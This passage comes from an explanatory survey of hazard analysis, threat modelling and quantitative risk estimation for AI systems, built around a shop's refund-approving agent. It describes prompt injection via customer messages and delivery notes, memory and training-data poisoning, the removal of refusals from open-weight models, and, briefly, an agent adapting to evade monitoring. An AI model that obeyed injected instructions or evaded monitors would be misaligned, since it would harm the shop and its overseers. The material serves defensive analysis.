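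They warn against replacing scenarios with a list of separate causes, such as "approver is busy" and "record is missing", because a list hides how the causes combine and turns the exercise back into an FMEA. To include security, the analyst also asks in each of the four places whether an adversary could cause the scenario. For example, a customer might word a message so that the agent repeats a false claim as fact.

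### From missing feedback to a requirement

In the feedback scenario, the approver deciding on the €400 claim has to know whether the parcel arrived, what the customer paid and whether the shop has already refunded anything on the order. All of that is in the shop's records, but the approver sees only the summary and recommendation that the agent writes after reading them.

She is supposed to catch the agent's mistakes but has nothing to compare the summary with, so more training or a warning to be careful would not help.

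The analyst can now write requirements that deal with this:

- R-1: Before the approver can approve a refund above €200, her screen must show the order, delivery and refund records, taken directly from the shop's database. [UCA-2]
- R-2: If any of these records does not load, the payment software must reject her approval. [UCA-2]
- R-3: When the agent's summary wrongly supports a claim, the approver must accept no more than 10 per cent of such claims. [UCA-2]

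The shop can test all three before release. For R-1, a tester opens some cases and compares the screen with the database. For R-2, the tester disconnects the database and tries to approve a refund.

R-3 takes more work to check. The shop could prepare 100 wrongful claims in which the agent's summary is wrong but the records are right, and mix them with ordinary cases. If the approver accepts four or fewer, the shop can be fairly confident that she meets the requirement, because someone who accepted 10 per cent of such claims in the long run would accept so few only about 2 times in 100. This assumes that the cases are independent and like the ones she will see at work, and that she can't tell which are tests. A pass would support using the fault tree's original figure of 0.10 for her acceptance rate instead of 0.50. The shop should repeat the test after release because her habits may change.

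Access to the records may not be enough. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem with AI coding agents in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*. A human reviewer who reads the agent's explanation alongside its code tends to confirm the explanation instead of judging the code independently. They argue that even a careful reviewer with plenty of time can do this. If the approver fails the test for R-3, the shop could withhold the agent's recommendation until she has seen the records and noted her own view.

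Each remedy can also create new problems. Reading the records takes time, so late approvals (UCA-5) become more likely unless the shop adds staff. The records can also be wrong, in which case the approver and the agent will make the same mistake. R-1 does not address this common cause. A second AI model to check the first would introduce its own faults. Leveson cites a NASA experimental aircraft with two versions of its control software. Every software problem in flight testing came from the extra system that managed the two versions, not from the simpler control software.

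### What STPA leaves to the analyst

The results depend on the control structure diagram, and Carlucci and colleagues say that different analysts with the same sources would plausibly draw different diagrams and find different hazards. They regard this as normal for such methods, which still depend on an analyst's judgement but let others inspect it.

Some errors in the diagram do little damage. According to Leveson and Thomas, an analyst who labels a command as feedback will not ask about it in step three, which covers missing or late commands, but will find the same problem in step four when asking about missing or late feedback. Omissions are more serious, because if nobody thinks of the card company, the table will have no row to prompt a question about it. Control structures also usually leave out physical relationships, such as how a fire could spread between two machines that never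 exchange a command.

STPA can also produce very long lists. The approver's one action gave six unsafe control actions, each with four places to look for causes. If all nine actions in the table of controllers were like this one, the analyst would have 9 × 6 × 4 = 216 questions, many with several answers. Leveson and Thomas recommend starting with a coarse diagram and adding detail later, which helps. Carlucci and colleagues used one language model to suggest scenarios and another to group them, but they warn that this can skew which scenarios people consider and does not ensure a complete list.

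Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking these scenarios by the loss they lead to. The method includes no ranking by likelihood, and they distrust early estimates of probability, partly because they have seen engineers dismiss realistic scenarios as extremely unlikely. In one of their examples, an aircraft battery manufacturer calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

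Their distrust is reasonable, but the shop still has to decide what to fix first. Most of its scenarios lead to L-1, so ranking them by loss would barely separate them. Klein and colleagues add a step in which engineers chart possible fixes by effort and impact. The shop could also estimate likelihoods where it can measure them, as it can for the approver, and acknowledge that it has no good number for the rest. Carlucci and colleagues declined to rank their own findings because they had no operational data and did not want to imply false precision.

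### STECA: checking the first description

STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis) applies the same ideas when little more than a written proposal exists. At that stage, engineers usually have a "concept of operations", a document that describes in ordinary language what a system is for and how people will use it. Cody Fleming developed STECA in an MIT doctoral thesis, *Safety-driven early concept analysis and development* (2015).

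Fleming and Leveson argue that preliminary hazard analysis, the usual early method, gives designers little they can use. One such analysis, for a new air traffic system, listed "human error" and "design flaw, coding error, software OS problem" as possible causes. These could apply to almost any system, so listing them does not help anyone choose between two designs.

With STECA, the analyst reads the text to identify who or what controls each process, how commands reach it and what feedback comes back. The analyst then uses this information to build a control structure and checks whether every control loop is complete, whether someone has each responsibility that safety depends on, and whether two controllers can work against each other.

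Suppose the shop's first proposal reads: "An AI agent will handle refunds. Staff will review large ones. We will keep logs and check them regularly." The sentence about logs describes feedback but no action in response, so that loop is incomplete. No one is responsible for deciding what counts as "large" or for changing the figure when prices rise. And if the warehouse can send a replacement while the agent pays a refund, a customer may get both. The shop could fix all of this by editing the proposal before anyone writes software.

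The check is only as reliable as the document, which may leave out safeguards that the organisation has. The shop, for example, may have a log reviewer with clear authority whom nobody thought to mention. Carlucci and colleagues therefore work in two passes. They first record what the official documents leave out, without guessing at the missing details. They then look for other evidence on whether each requirement holds in practice, and label the requirement "evidenced", "violated" or "unknown".

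Long lists are a problem here too. Carlucci and colleagues found about 50 separate items in their first pass over AI companies' public documents. STECA also can't reveal problems that only arise from later design choices, such as the layout of the approver's screen, so it can give STPA a better starting diagram but can't replace it.

### FRAM: ordinary variation that adds up

The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel developed the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) and published a book on it in 2012. An analyst using FRAM assumes that controls work as designed and asks whether normal variations in everyday work could still combine to cause harm.

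The analyst divides the work into functions, activities such as "decide on a large refund", and describes up to six aspects of each. For this function, the input is the agent's recommendation and the output is an approval or refusal. The precondition is that the warehouse has scanned the returned item. The resource is the approver's time, the control is the refund policy, and the time aspect is the deadline promised to the customer. Functions connect when the output of one supplies an aspect of another. For example, the warehouse's scan is the output of "receive returns" and meets the precondition of "decide on a large refund".

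The analyst then asks what would happen if several functions were at the edge of their acceptable range at once. Suppose the shop is busy with returns in January. The warehouse takes three days to scan a parcel instead of one, so managers tell staff not to hold up a refund because a scan is missing. The approver spends one minute on each case instead of three. The log reviewer reads a tenth of the logs instead of a fifth. A manager might accept any one of these changes for a few weeks. Together, however, they could allow a customer who asked for a return label but forgot to post the parcel to receive €400. The missing scan looks normal, the approver has no time to ring the warehouse, and the log reviewer will probably never open the case.

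Leveson describes something similar in the Bhopal disaster of 1984. Union Carbide and its Indian subsidiary had saved money by eliminating refrigeration, putting off maintenance and reducing the workforce. Together, these decisions moved the plant towards a state in which any slight error could cause a major accident, though no single one made it so dangerous. An analyst can include this kind of drift in STPA as a control that becomes inadequate over time, but it is the main subject of FRAM.

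Leveson and Hollnagel disagree about what safety engineers already do. Hollnagel contrasts his approach, "Safety-II", with an older "Safety-I" that he describes as mainly reacting to accidents. In *Safety III* (2020), Leveson replies that his account bears little or no resemblance to safety engineering over at least the past 70 years. A later version (2026) gives the example of hospitals, which introduce infection control without waiting for a crisis. FRAM could be useful whoever is right about this history.

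FRAM's practical demands are a bigger obstacle before release. Hollnagel designed it for work as people actually do it. An analyst has to observe that work, and nobody has yet worked with a system that has not been built. The shop could watch staff handle refunds without the agent, or run a small trial, but either would give only a rough idea of how staff will behave after a year with the agent. Carlucci and colleagues had to rely on public documents, so their analysis describes work as somebody imagined it. They also had to set aside FRAM's assumption that technology varies little, because it does not hold for an AI agent.

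FRAM also assumes that people and machines are doing their best in imperfect conditions. The customer who forgot to post the parcel fits that assumption. But once dishonest customers learn that the shop pays without a scan in January, they will save their claims for then, and the gaps will no longer coincide by chance. Carlucci and colleagues point out that the assumption would also fail if an AI agent adapted its behaviour to evade monitoring.

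## Threat modelling against people who would misuse or attack the system

Computer security specialists plan for people who look for gaps in a system and choose their moment, like the dishonest customers who save their claims for January. Many of these specialists organise the work around four questions from Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*:

- What are we working on?
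- What can go wrong?
- What will we do about it?
- Did we do a good job?

The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, written by a group of practitioners, changes the last question to "Did we do a good enough job?" This wording is more realistic because the search for attacks is never complete.

To answer the first question, analysts often draw a data-flow diagram. It shows the people outside the system, the programs that process data, the places that store it, and an arrow for each movement of data. Analysts then mark the trust boundaries, where data or commands pass between parts that different people control or that have different permissions.

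The obvious trust boundary in the refund system is between the customer and the agent, since anyone can write a message. A less obvious one is between the agent and the order records, because customers write some of what is in the shop's database, such as delivery notes and reasons for a return. A third is between the agent and the payment software. The agent has read text from strangers by the time it requests a payment, so the payment software should check the request as carefully as if a stranger had sent it.

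### STRIDE and attack trees

For the second question, many analysts use STRIDE, a list of six kinds of threat. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg created it in 1999 and Microsoft later popularised it. The analyst goes through the diagram and considers each kind of threat in turn.

| Threat | Meaning | Example in the refund system |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone else | A thief logs in as a customer and claims a refund on her order |
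| Tampering | Changing data or software without permission | A warehouse worker edits a record so that a delivered parcel looks lost |
| Repudiation | Denying an action that nobody can prove | An employee approves a friend's claim on a shared login and later denies it |
| Information disclosure | Revealing data to the wrong person | The agent tells a caller where another customer lives |
| Denial of service | Making the system unavailable | Thousands of fake claims delay the refunds that the shop owes |
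| Elevation of privilege | Gaining powers that one should not have | A customer's message makes the agent ignore the refund policy |

The customer who falsely reports five missing €150 items doesn't fit well anywhere in this table, because STRIDE lists ways to break a system's security and he can make his false claim without doing so. He uses his own account, changes no records and asks only for payments that the agent has permission to make.

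An attack tree makes it easier to include an attacker because the analyst starts from the attacker's goal. The tree has that goal at the top and uses the same AND and OR gates as a fault tree. The estimates of effort below are invented.

- **Goal: get €750 that the shop does not owe** (OR: any route is enough)
  - **Route A:** Report five missing €150 items in separate messages. This takes ten minutes and no skill.
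  - **Route B** (AND: both must happen)
    - Get the agent to recommend one large refund, with a convincing lie or a hidden instruction. This takes an evening of trial and error.
    - The approver accepts the recommendation without checking. This takes no effort if she is busy.
  - **Route C** (AND: both must happen)
    - Steal the approver's password. This takes days and some skill.
    - Use her account to approve the refund before anyone notices.

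With a fault tree, the analyst adds up the probabilities of the routes, but an attacker chooses one, usually the easiest, and can try another if it fails. If the shop applies the €200 limit to whole orders, it closes Route A, and some dishonest customers will move on to Route B. The shop should judge its safeguards by the easiest route they leave open. Better password security would make little difference while the ten-minute route still worked.

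### When a message can also be an instruction

The agent should read a customer's message for facts about the order, but a language model may also follow instructions in it. In 2026 guidance, Microsoft explains that older software treats untrusted input as data, while AI systems receive conversation and instructions in a single stream. The shop's software, for instance, joins the refund policy, the customer's message and the order records into one text and sends it to the model. Microsoft advises teams to treat this assembly step as its own security boundary.

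Security specialists call the attack prompt injection, after SQL injection, in which someone types a database command into a web form. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data separately. Language models have no equally reliable way to separate the two, and *PHANTOM-B* (Shostack, 2026) calls prompt injection "currently unsolvable". In Shostack's example, an employee claims expenses for a stay at the Ritz and adds a story about a grandmother who found it better to approve her staff's excessive expenses than to argue. Shostack expects the claim to be approved if a language model handles it and there are no other controls.

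An attacker can also put the instruction in material the model will process later, such as a web page, an image or a document. In the shop, the attacker could put it in a delivery note.

Suppose a filter stops 99 per cent of these messages, each independently of the others. An attacker who sends 100 different versions has about a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>) of getting at least one through. If the shop suspends an account after three blocked messages, the chance falls to about 3 per cent per account. Both figures are probably too low, because attackers learn from their failures and share what works.

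Microsoft therefore recommends assuming that the model may misunderstand, and designing the rest of the system to limit the damage from a successful attack. For example, if the payment software enforces a €200 limit on each order, a successful injection cannot make the agent pay out more than €200 per order.

Microsoft also argues against ranking threats by impact multiplied by likelihood. In a system with very many users, something that happens once in a million interactions could happen thousands of times a day. It advises setting priorities by impact and using likelihood to choose the response. Rare but severe failures may need a person to step in, while frequent ones need automatic controls. The argument from scale is weaker for a small shop. At 300 refunds a week, a one-in-a-million accident would happen about once in 64 years, although an attacker who knows how to trigger the failure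 can cause it on the first day.

### What else needs protecting

An AI system adds the model, its training data, its tools and its memory to the list of things to protect. How much a company can do to protect each one depends on its role, so Shostack + Associates' *Strategy for threat modeling AI* begins by distinguishing companies that train a model from those that operate someone else's and those that call one over the internet.

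The shop only calls a model, so it cannot inspect or change the training data. An attacker who can plant documents in that data may be able to change how the model behaves when a certain phrase appears. Shostack cites research in which about 250 documents were enough across a wide range of model sizes. The shop can consider this risk when it chooses a model. If it later trains the model on old refund conversations, it will have to check them for planted text, since customers wrote half of them.

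An agent's tools determine how much harm it can do if manipulated. Microsoft advises developers to give an agent only the access it needs and to require confirmation for high-risk actions. The refund agent needs to read the order in question, but it doesn't need to edit that order or open other customers' orders.

An attack can outlast a conversation if the agent keeps notes between conversations. One customer could plant a false rule, such as "damaged goods need no photo", that the agent then applies to everyone. The shop could prevent this by having the agent start each case without notes from earlier ones.

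### ATLAS, MAESTRO and PHANTOM-B

Analysts can add to their own ideas by consulting ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. In September 2025 it contained 15 tactics (attackers' aims), 66 techniques for achieving them, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies, according to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025). Each technique has a label for the strength of the evidence. "Feasible", for example, means that the technique has worked in a research setting.

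MITRE now updates the ATLAS catalogue every month. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that a project with companies such as Microsoft and JPMorganChase helped develop more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, many of them for agents and language models.

MITRE's staff have also used ATLAS to study incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. They matched the events in each incident to techniques in the catalogue and drew the sequence of each attack. They then looked for "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on (Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*). Blocking one of these can close several routes of attack at once.

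MAESTRO is a method designed for agents, in which the analyst divides the system into layers, such as infrastructure, models, agents and plugins, and looks for threats in each one. Infosecurity Magazine recommends it for the first of the four questions and ATLAS for the second. Shostack rates MAESTRO as very hard to learn because it does not follow the four questions, though he did not evaluate the threats it covers. The layers seem most useful when different companies run them. For a system as small as the shop's, a data-flow diagram is probably enough.

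Shostack published his own tool, PHANTOM-B, in July 2026 for teams that build products on language models. Its eight prompts fit on a wallet card. The analyst applies them to the language-model parts of the diagram and uses STRIDE for the whole system.

| Prompt | A question for the shop |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Can a customer's message change what the agent does? |
| Hallucination | What if the agent cites a returns policy that does not exist? |
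| Anthropomorphization | Are we expecting the agent to obey "never pay twice" as a person would? |
| Non-explainability | Can we tell a customer why the agent refused her claim? |
| Training issues | Could someone have planted bad data in the model's training? |
| Over-reliance | Does the approver accept whatever the agent recommends? |
| Missing security engineering | Do staff still share passwords? |
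| Biases | Does the agent refuse more claims from people who write poor English? |

Several of these need no attacker, so the list is wider than STRIDE. It is narrower in other ways, because Shostack left out defences, as well as threats that concern only the companies that train models.

In *The Pentagon, China, AI and PHANTOM-B*, Shostack (2026) applies the over-reliance prompt to a near miss that CNN reported in September 2026. American forces had almost acted against a Chinese ship because an analyst's report relied on a chatbot that had misidentified the cargo. Shostack suggests that the prompt could have led to a checklist question such as "have you checked the key facts". That may be right, but it is easy to pick the right prompt after the event. He also rates PHANTOM-B as easy to learn and ATLAS as hard, but his company sells training in threat modelling, so an independent comparison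 would be more convincing.

### From a misuse route to a threshold and a test

AI developers also worry about people who would use a model to attack others, for example with a biological or chemical weapon or a large cyberattack. A threat model for severe misuse describes the actor, the actor's resources, the route to harm, the hardest steps on that route, and the uplift at those steps. Uplift is how much an AI system increases a person's ability to do harm beyond what existing tools allow. Uplift matters because a lack of ability has held back mass-casualty attacks more than a lack of motivation has, as Klempner (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability*.

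Developers are often vague about who might misuse or attack their systems. In a master's project at Tsinghua University, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) compared the safety policies of twelve developers as of April 2026. The coding company Magic described a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Others used labels such as "well-resourced" without explaining them, and Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no actor for either weapons or cyberattacks. Zhang proposes describing every actor by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time.

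In a hypothetical example, a harmful project has four steps, all of which must succeed. The actor is a group of three science graduates with €50,000 and six months. They could complete steps 1, 2 and 4 with a search engine and enough time. Step 3 requires a practical skill that normally takes years to learn, and groups like this usually fail there. A model that gets them through step 3 removes the main obstacle, while one that saves them a week on step 1 changes little.

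The developer can now write a capability threshold, the point at which stronger safeguards apply: "The model enables three science graduates to complete step 3 within six months."

The developer can design the test from the same description. Nobody should carry out the real step 3, so the developer needs a harmless task that depends on the same skill. Testing can begin with a cheap automated test. If the model cannot answer basic questions about the skill even with good prompting, it probably offers little uplift, and the developer can stop there for now. If it answers well, experts can try to get better performance from it.

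The most direct test is an uplift trial. Suppose the developer recruits 120 science graduates and randomly gives half of them the model and the other half only a search engine. If 3 of the 60 without the model complete the task, compared with 15 of the 60 with it, the success rate rises from 5 to 25 per cent, which is too large a difference to put down to chance. The developer should decide how large a rise would cross the threshold before seeing the results.

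Zhang describes a trial from March 2026 in which beginners answered biosecurity questions. Those with access to several leading models were about four times as accurate as those with only internet search. This is good evidence of uplift in knowledge, but weaker evidence of uplift in steps that depend on practical skill.

The actor's resources also determine how many attempts the model should be given in testing. If it succeeds in 2 per cent of attempts, someone who can make 5 attempts has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one success, while someone who can make 100 has about an 87 per cent chance. This assumes that the attempts are independent and that the person can tell when one has worked. A developer who allows the model only five attempts is assuming, perhaps without noticing, that an attacker could make no more than that.

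A low score supports only a limited conclusion. The group might get past step 3 another way, such as by hiring an expert, and a trial with graduates is a poor guide to what a government laboratory could do with the model. The hardest step can also change, so once a model makes step 3 easy, the developer has to reassess the other three.

### Starting from the disaster

In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has already gone badly wrong and work out how it happened. Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center published one in autumn 2026 about a major terrorist attack that AI makes possible. Stephen Casper, a co-author, explained it in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* in the Harvard Gazette.

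The researchers first defined the event as a terrorist incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, using thresholds from AI laws. They then concluded that the attackers would probably have used either an open-weight model, which anyone can download, or a closed model with poor safeguards.

Attackers have to trick a closed model through a service that the developer controls. The developer can remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse, monitor conversations and block suspicious users. Casper considers these measures strong together, though not perfect. With an open-weight model, attackers could use it as released, pay at most a few thousand dollars to train away its refusals, or download a copy that someone else has already altered. Casper says about 15,000 such copies are available on Hugging Face, the largest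 site for sharing models.

The developer of a closed model can add a safeguard after release or withdraw the model, but nobody can recall every copy of a model whose weights are public. The threat model for an open-weight model therefore has to be good enough when the release is signed off. The pre-mortem also suggests that attackers will avoid the best-protected models, just as a dishonest customer avoids the harder routes in the attack tree. If so, stronger safeguards on those models would prevent fewer attacks than their developers might hope.

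Because the exercise takes the attack as given, it can't show how likely one is. Casper thinks the risk could become credible "within months, or a year or two, if not now". The definition also leaves out harm that no terrorist intends. The Gazette's introduction to the interview mentions AI agents that broke into company and government systems, but such a break-in would not count as the event in the pre-mortem, however much damage it did. A hazard analysis that started from the same deaths and damage would include it.

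### The enemies that analysts already know

A common objection to threat modelling is that analysts tend to imagine adversaries they have already faced. According to CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal on terrorism from the US military academy at West Point, senior American officials before 11 September 2001 were so preoccupied with states such as Iraq that they discounted al-Qaeda.

Catalogues can reinforce the habit. Zhang criticises ATLAS and ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of cyberattacks, for describing what attackers have already done, whereas a developer about to release a model needs to think about people who have not acted yet. For example, MITRE added an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems to ATT&CK in October 2026, after it had happened (MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026)). The criticism is a little harsh on ATLAS, which also includes techniques that have only worked in research.

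AI developers have concentrated on mass-casualty weapons and major cyberattacks, and may be missing more ordinary violence. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Homeland Security News Wire) describes a researcher's interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, a Nigerian terrorist group, who said it had used leading AI models to improve its weapons, tactics and security. These accounts are self-reported, and none of the uses was catastrophic by itself. A test built around one very hard step would probably miss this kind of help. Breaking Defense (2026) published a call for AI companies to treat conventional attacks as about as important as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones.

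One reply to the objection is to describe attackers by their resources rather than their identity. "Three graduates with €50,000 and six months" covers a terrorist cell, a criminal gang and an aggrieved group that nobody has heard of yet. Another reply is to prepare for many scenarios at once. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) recommends identifying the capabilities that a wide range of scenarios would require, so that preparation depends less on predicting which scenario will occur.

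Imagining more threats does not always improve a threat model, though. Weeks after the September 2001 attacks, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States, and CTC Sentinel describes their strong influence on the president and his war cabinet. Fear of such weapons then became excessive. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns of a similar problem with AI, where claims about terrorism often rest on speculative worst cases. CSIS expects terrorists to rely mostly on widely available tools and to improve gradually.

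The most practical response is to favour safeguards that do not depend on correctly guessing who the attacker is. A €200 limit on each order works against a professional fraudster, a customer who claims twice by mistake, and an agent that has misread the policy. Model developers have fewer such safeguards against severe misuse, so they still have to decide whose abilities to test for, and they can easily choose the wrong group.

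## Putting numbers on a threat model

An analyst who can estimate a few quantities can turn a threat model into a figure for expected harm. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), from the research group SaferAI, divides the work into building a scenario, which traces how a danger leads to harm, and putting numbers on it. The basic formula is:

**expected yearly harm = actors × attempts per actor × product of the step probabilities × harm per success**

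Each step probability has to assume that the attacker has already completed the earlier steps.

Companies have used similar calculations for cyber risk for some time. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) as the most mature framework. FAIR combines how often attackers try, how vulnerable the target is and how much a successful attack costs.

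### Fraud against the refund desk

As an example with invented numbers, suppose 20 groups of fraudsters target the online shop and each makes five attempts a year. To succeed in an attempt, a group has to get hold of customer accounts with real orders, have a batch of false claims accepted, and collect €10,000 before anyone notices the pattern.

| | Human staff | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 20 × 5 = 100 | 20 × 5 = 100 |
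| Group gets hold of accounts | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shop accepts the false claims | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Group collects before anyone notices | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Successes per year | 1 | 4 |
| Expected yearly harm | €10,000 | €40,000 |

The agent adds €30,000 a year. The total is a product, so halving any factor halves it, and the shop can look for the factor that is cheapest to halve.

The shop has not measured the agent's two new probabilities, 0.4 and 0.2. If each could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the number of successes could range from 100 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1 to 100 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 16. At the low end the agent is no worse than the staff, and at the high end it costs the shop €160,000.

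The result reaches either end of the range only if both estimates are wrong by the full factor of two in the same direction. A Monte Carlo simulation accounts for how unlikely that is by picking a random value for each uncertain quantity from its range, multiplying the values together, and repeating this thousands of times. Suppose the shop is 90 per cent confident that each estimate is within a factor of two, thinks errors in either direction equally likely, and treats the two errors as independent. Then about 90 per cent of the results fall between 1.5 and 11 successes.

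The average result is about 4.8 successes, or €48,000, more than the €40,000 from the best guesses. Doubling a number adds more than halving it takes away, so uncertainty raises the average. The simulation also gives about a 6 per cent chance of losing more than €100,000, which a manager may care about more than the average.

### When the steps are linked

The last two steps may also share a common cause. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that fraudsters are passing around wording that fools the agent. The last two steps succeed with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.35 if they are, and 0.1 and 0.05 if they are not. The averages are still 0.4 and 0.2, but the chance of getting through both steps is 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.125, not 0.08. The shop should expect 6.25 successes a year instead of 4.

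A Bayesian network is a diagram for calculations like this one. Each node is a variable, such as "the wording is circulating", and arrows show which variables affect the probabilities of others. The analyst can update these probabilities as evidence comes in. For example, if the agent accepts one group's false claims, the chance that the wording is circulating rises from 50 per cent to 0.35 ÷ (0.35 + 0.05) = 87.5 per cent, and the forecast for a full year rises to nearly 11 successes.

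The drawback is the number of estimates required. A yes-or-no node that depends on three other yes-or-no nodes needs eight probabilities, one for each combination of their values. Jackson and colleagues point out that experts struggle to give well-calibrated figures for all of them.

Where there is no data, analysts use structured procedures to get estimates from experts. In one of these, IDEA (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), each expert first works alone and gives a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. The experts then discuss their reasons and privately make new estimates, which the analyst combines. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), also from SaferAI, warns that experts may still give too much weight to a recent, prominent failure. It recommends treating their figures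 as initial estimates and updating them with data, such as results from a new model evaluation.

### SaferAI's models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

The most detailed attempt to do all this for AI is about cybercrime. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a type of target and a method. In the simplest, an amateur breaks into a company's email by phishing and changes the bank details on an invoice. In others, criminals hold a company's data to ransom, or a state sabotages an electricity supplier.

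They split each attack into steps using the 14 tactics in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue, leaving out any tactic whose failure would not stop the attack. They then estimated every factor for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help. These are some of their baseline figures for ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies by criminal groups of about ten people. They gave the true value a 5 per cent chance of being below the low figure and a 5 per cent chance of being above the high one.

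| Factor | Low | Most likely | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups making this kind of attack | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Break in through a public web application | 25% | 60% | 90% |
| Run malicious code | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Gain administrator rights | 25% | 70% | 90% |
| Find the important machines and files | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| Spread to other machines | 50% | 65% | 80% |
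| Collect data worth stealing | 75% | 90% | 95% |
| Keep control of the malware from outside | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Copy the data out | 70% | 85% | 90% |
| Encrypt the victim's files | 60% | 80% | 90% |

The most likely step values multiply to about 6 per cent, so 10 groups making 200 attempts each per year would succeed about 130 times a year. The estimate falls to one success in about twelve years if every factor takes its low value, and rises to about 8,500 a year if every factor takes its high value. If the errors in the factors are independent, a rough calculation narrows the 90 per cent range from a hundred-thousandfold to about a hundredfold. That is still very wide, and the calculation does not yet include any effect of AI.

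Some of the width comes from the estimate of 10 groups. Murray and colleagues began with about 700 ransomware affiliates and assumed that 200 were groups of the right size. They estimated that 40 per cent of those groups targeted companies of the right size, that 40 per cent of the groups that did so both stole and encrypted data, and that 29 per cent of those broke in through software flaws. Their sources disagreed about the 29 per cent figure, so they chose the most directly usable one.

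### From a benchmark score to a probability

To add AI to the threat model, Murray and colleagues used two sets of hacking tasks. Cybench consists of security puzzles, which they ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench uses real flaws in real software. Its tasks had no reliable difficulty ranking, so they had a language model rank them and asked an expert to check part of the ranking.

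They then asked experts, for example, how likely attackers who had already run their code would be to gain administrator rights with an AI that could do a given task and every easier one. The answers for successively harder tasks link a benchmark score to a probability for each step. The experts also estimated how the number of groups, the number of attempts and the damage would change.

Expressing a real model's score as "this task and every easier one" requires a rough approximation. The best BountyBench result available to Murray and colleagues came from an OpenAI agent that had solved five of the 47 tasks, ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 by difficulty. They added these ranks to get 113, found that the ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and credited the agent with the first 14 tasks. It had solved only two of those 14, and three much harder ones.

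The work was also slow. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For one scenario, each expert had to estimate ten factors at five levels of difficulty, making 50 estimates per round. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers got estimates from Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, by prompting it to answer as five different specialists, such as a malware analyst and a threat intelligence analyst. A human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

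### What the cyber models produced

AI at the level of October 2025 raised expected harm above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase for amateur phishing. Assuming an AI that could do every task in both benchmarks raised the estimates considerably further. In some scenarios the increase came mostly from more attacks, and in others it came mostly from attacks being more successful or more damaging.

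The seven-out-of-nine figure does not apply to cyberattacks in general, because Murray and colleagues included only scenarios where they expected AI to help. The evidence for the phishing result is also weak, because neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people.

In the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, expected harm fell. Claude's stated reasons were that current AI tools would slow skilled attackers down or mislead them. That may be right, but part of the fall came from Claude often narrowing the range of an estimate, which can lower the average even when the most likely value stays the same. For example, suppose the baseline is 1 to 40 groups, with 10 the most likely. Murray and colleagues use a standard formula for the average of such a range, (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6, which gives 13.5 if 1 and 40 are the limits. Narrowing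 the range to 5 to 15, with 10 still the most likely, lowers the average to 10 and expected harm by about a quarter.

Murray and colleagues could compare Claude's estimates with those of human experts only for ransomware against smaller companies, the one scenario the experts assessed. The probability estimates were within 6 per cent of each other on average, but Claude's estimates of quantities, such as the number of groups, were up to 70 per cent lower. These differences compounded, so the experts' estimate of the increase in total harm was sometimes more than ten times as large as Claude's. If the same gap exists in the other eight scenarios, the results for those scenarios are far too low.

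The human estimates also had problems. One expert's figure for a world with AI was a third of the baseline, perhaps because the expert had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty. The experts also disagreed more about quantities as the AI became more capable, and a few very high estimates made the average total harm higher than three-quarters of the simulated results. A decision-maker who saw only the average would not know how much it depended on those few estimates.

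For a release decision, the biggest gap is that the models assume attackers have full use of the AI's abilities. Murray and colleagues criticise capability thresholds partly because developers who use them cannot tell how much a safeguard reduces risk, but their own models cannot show this yet either. They suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards, which would be a simple change to the formula if somebody could estimate that chance. The models also leave out any response from defenders. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, which seems right. The comparisons between steps are more useful, for example for deciding which step needs a better test.

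### Adapting probabilistic risk assessment

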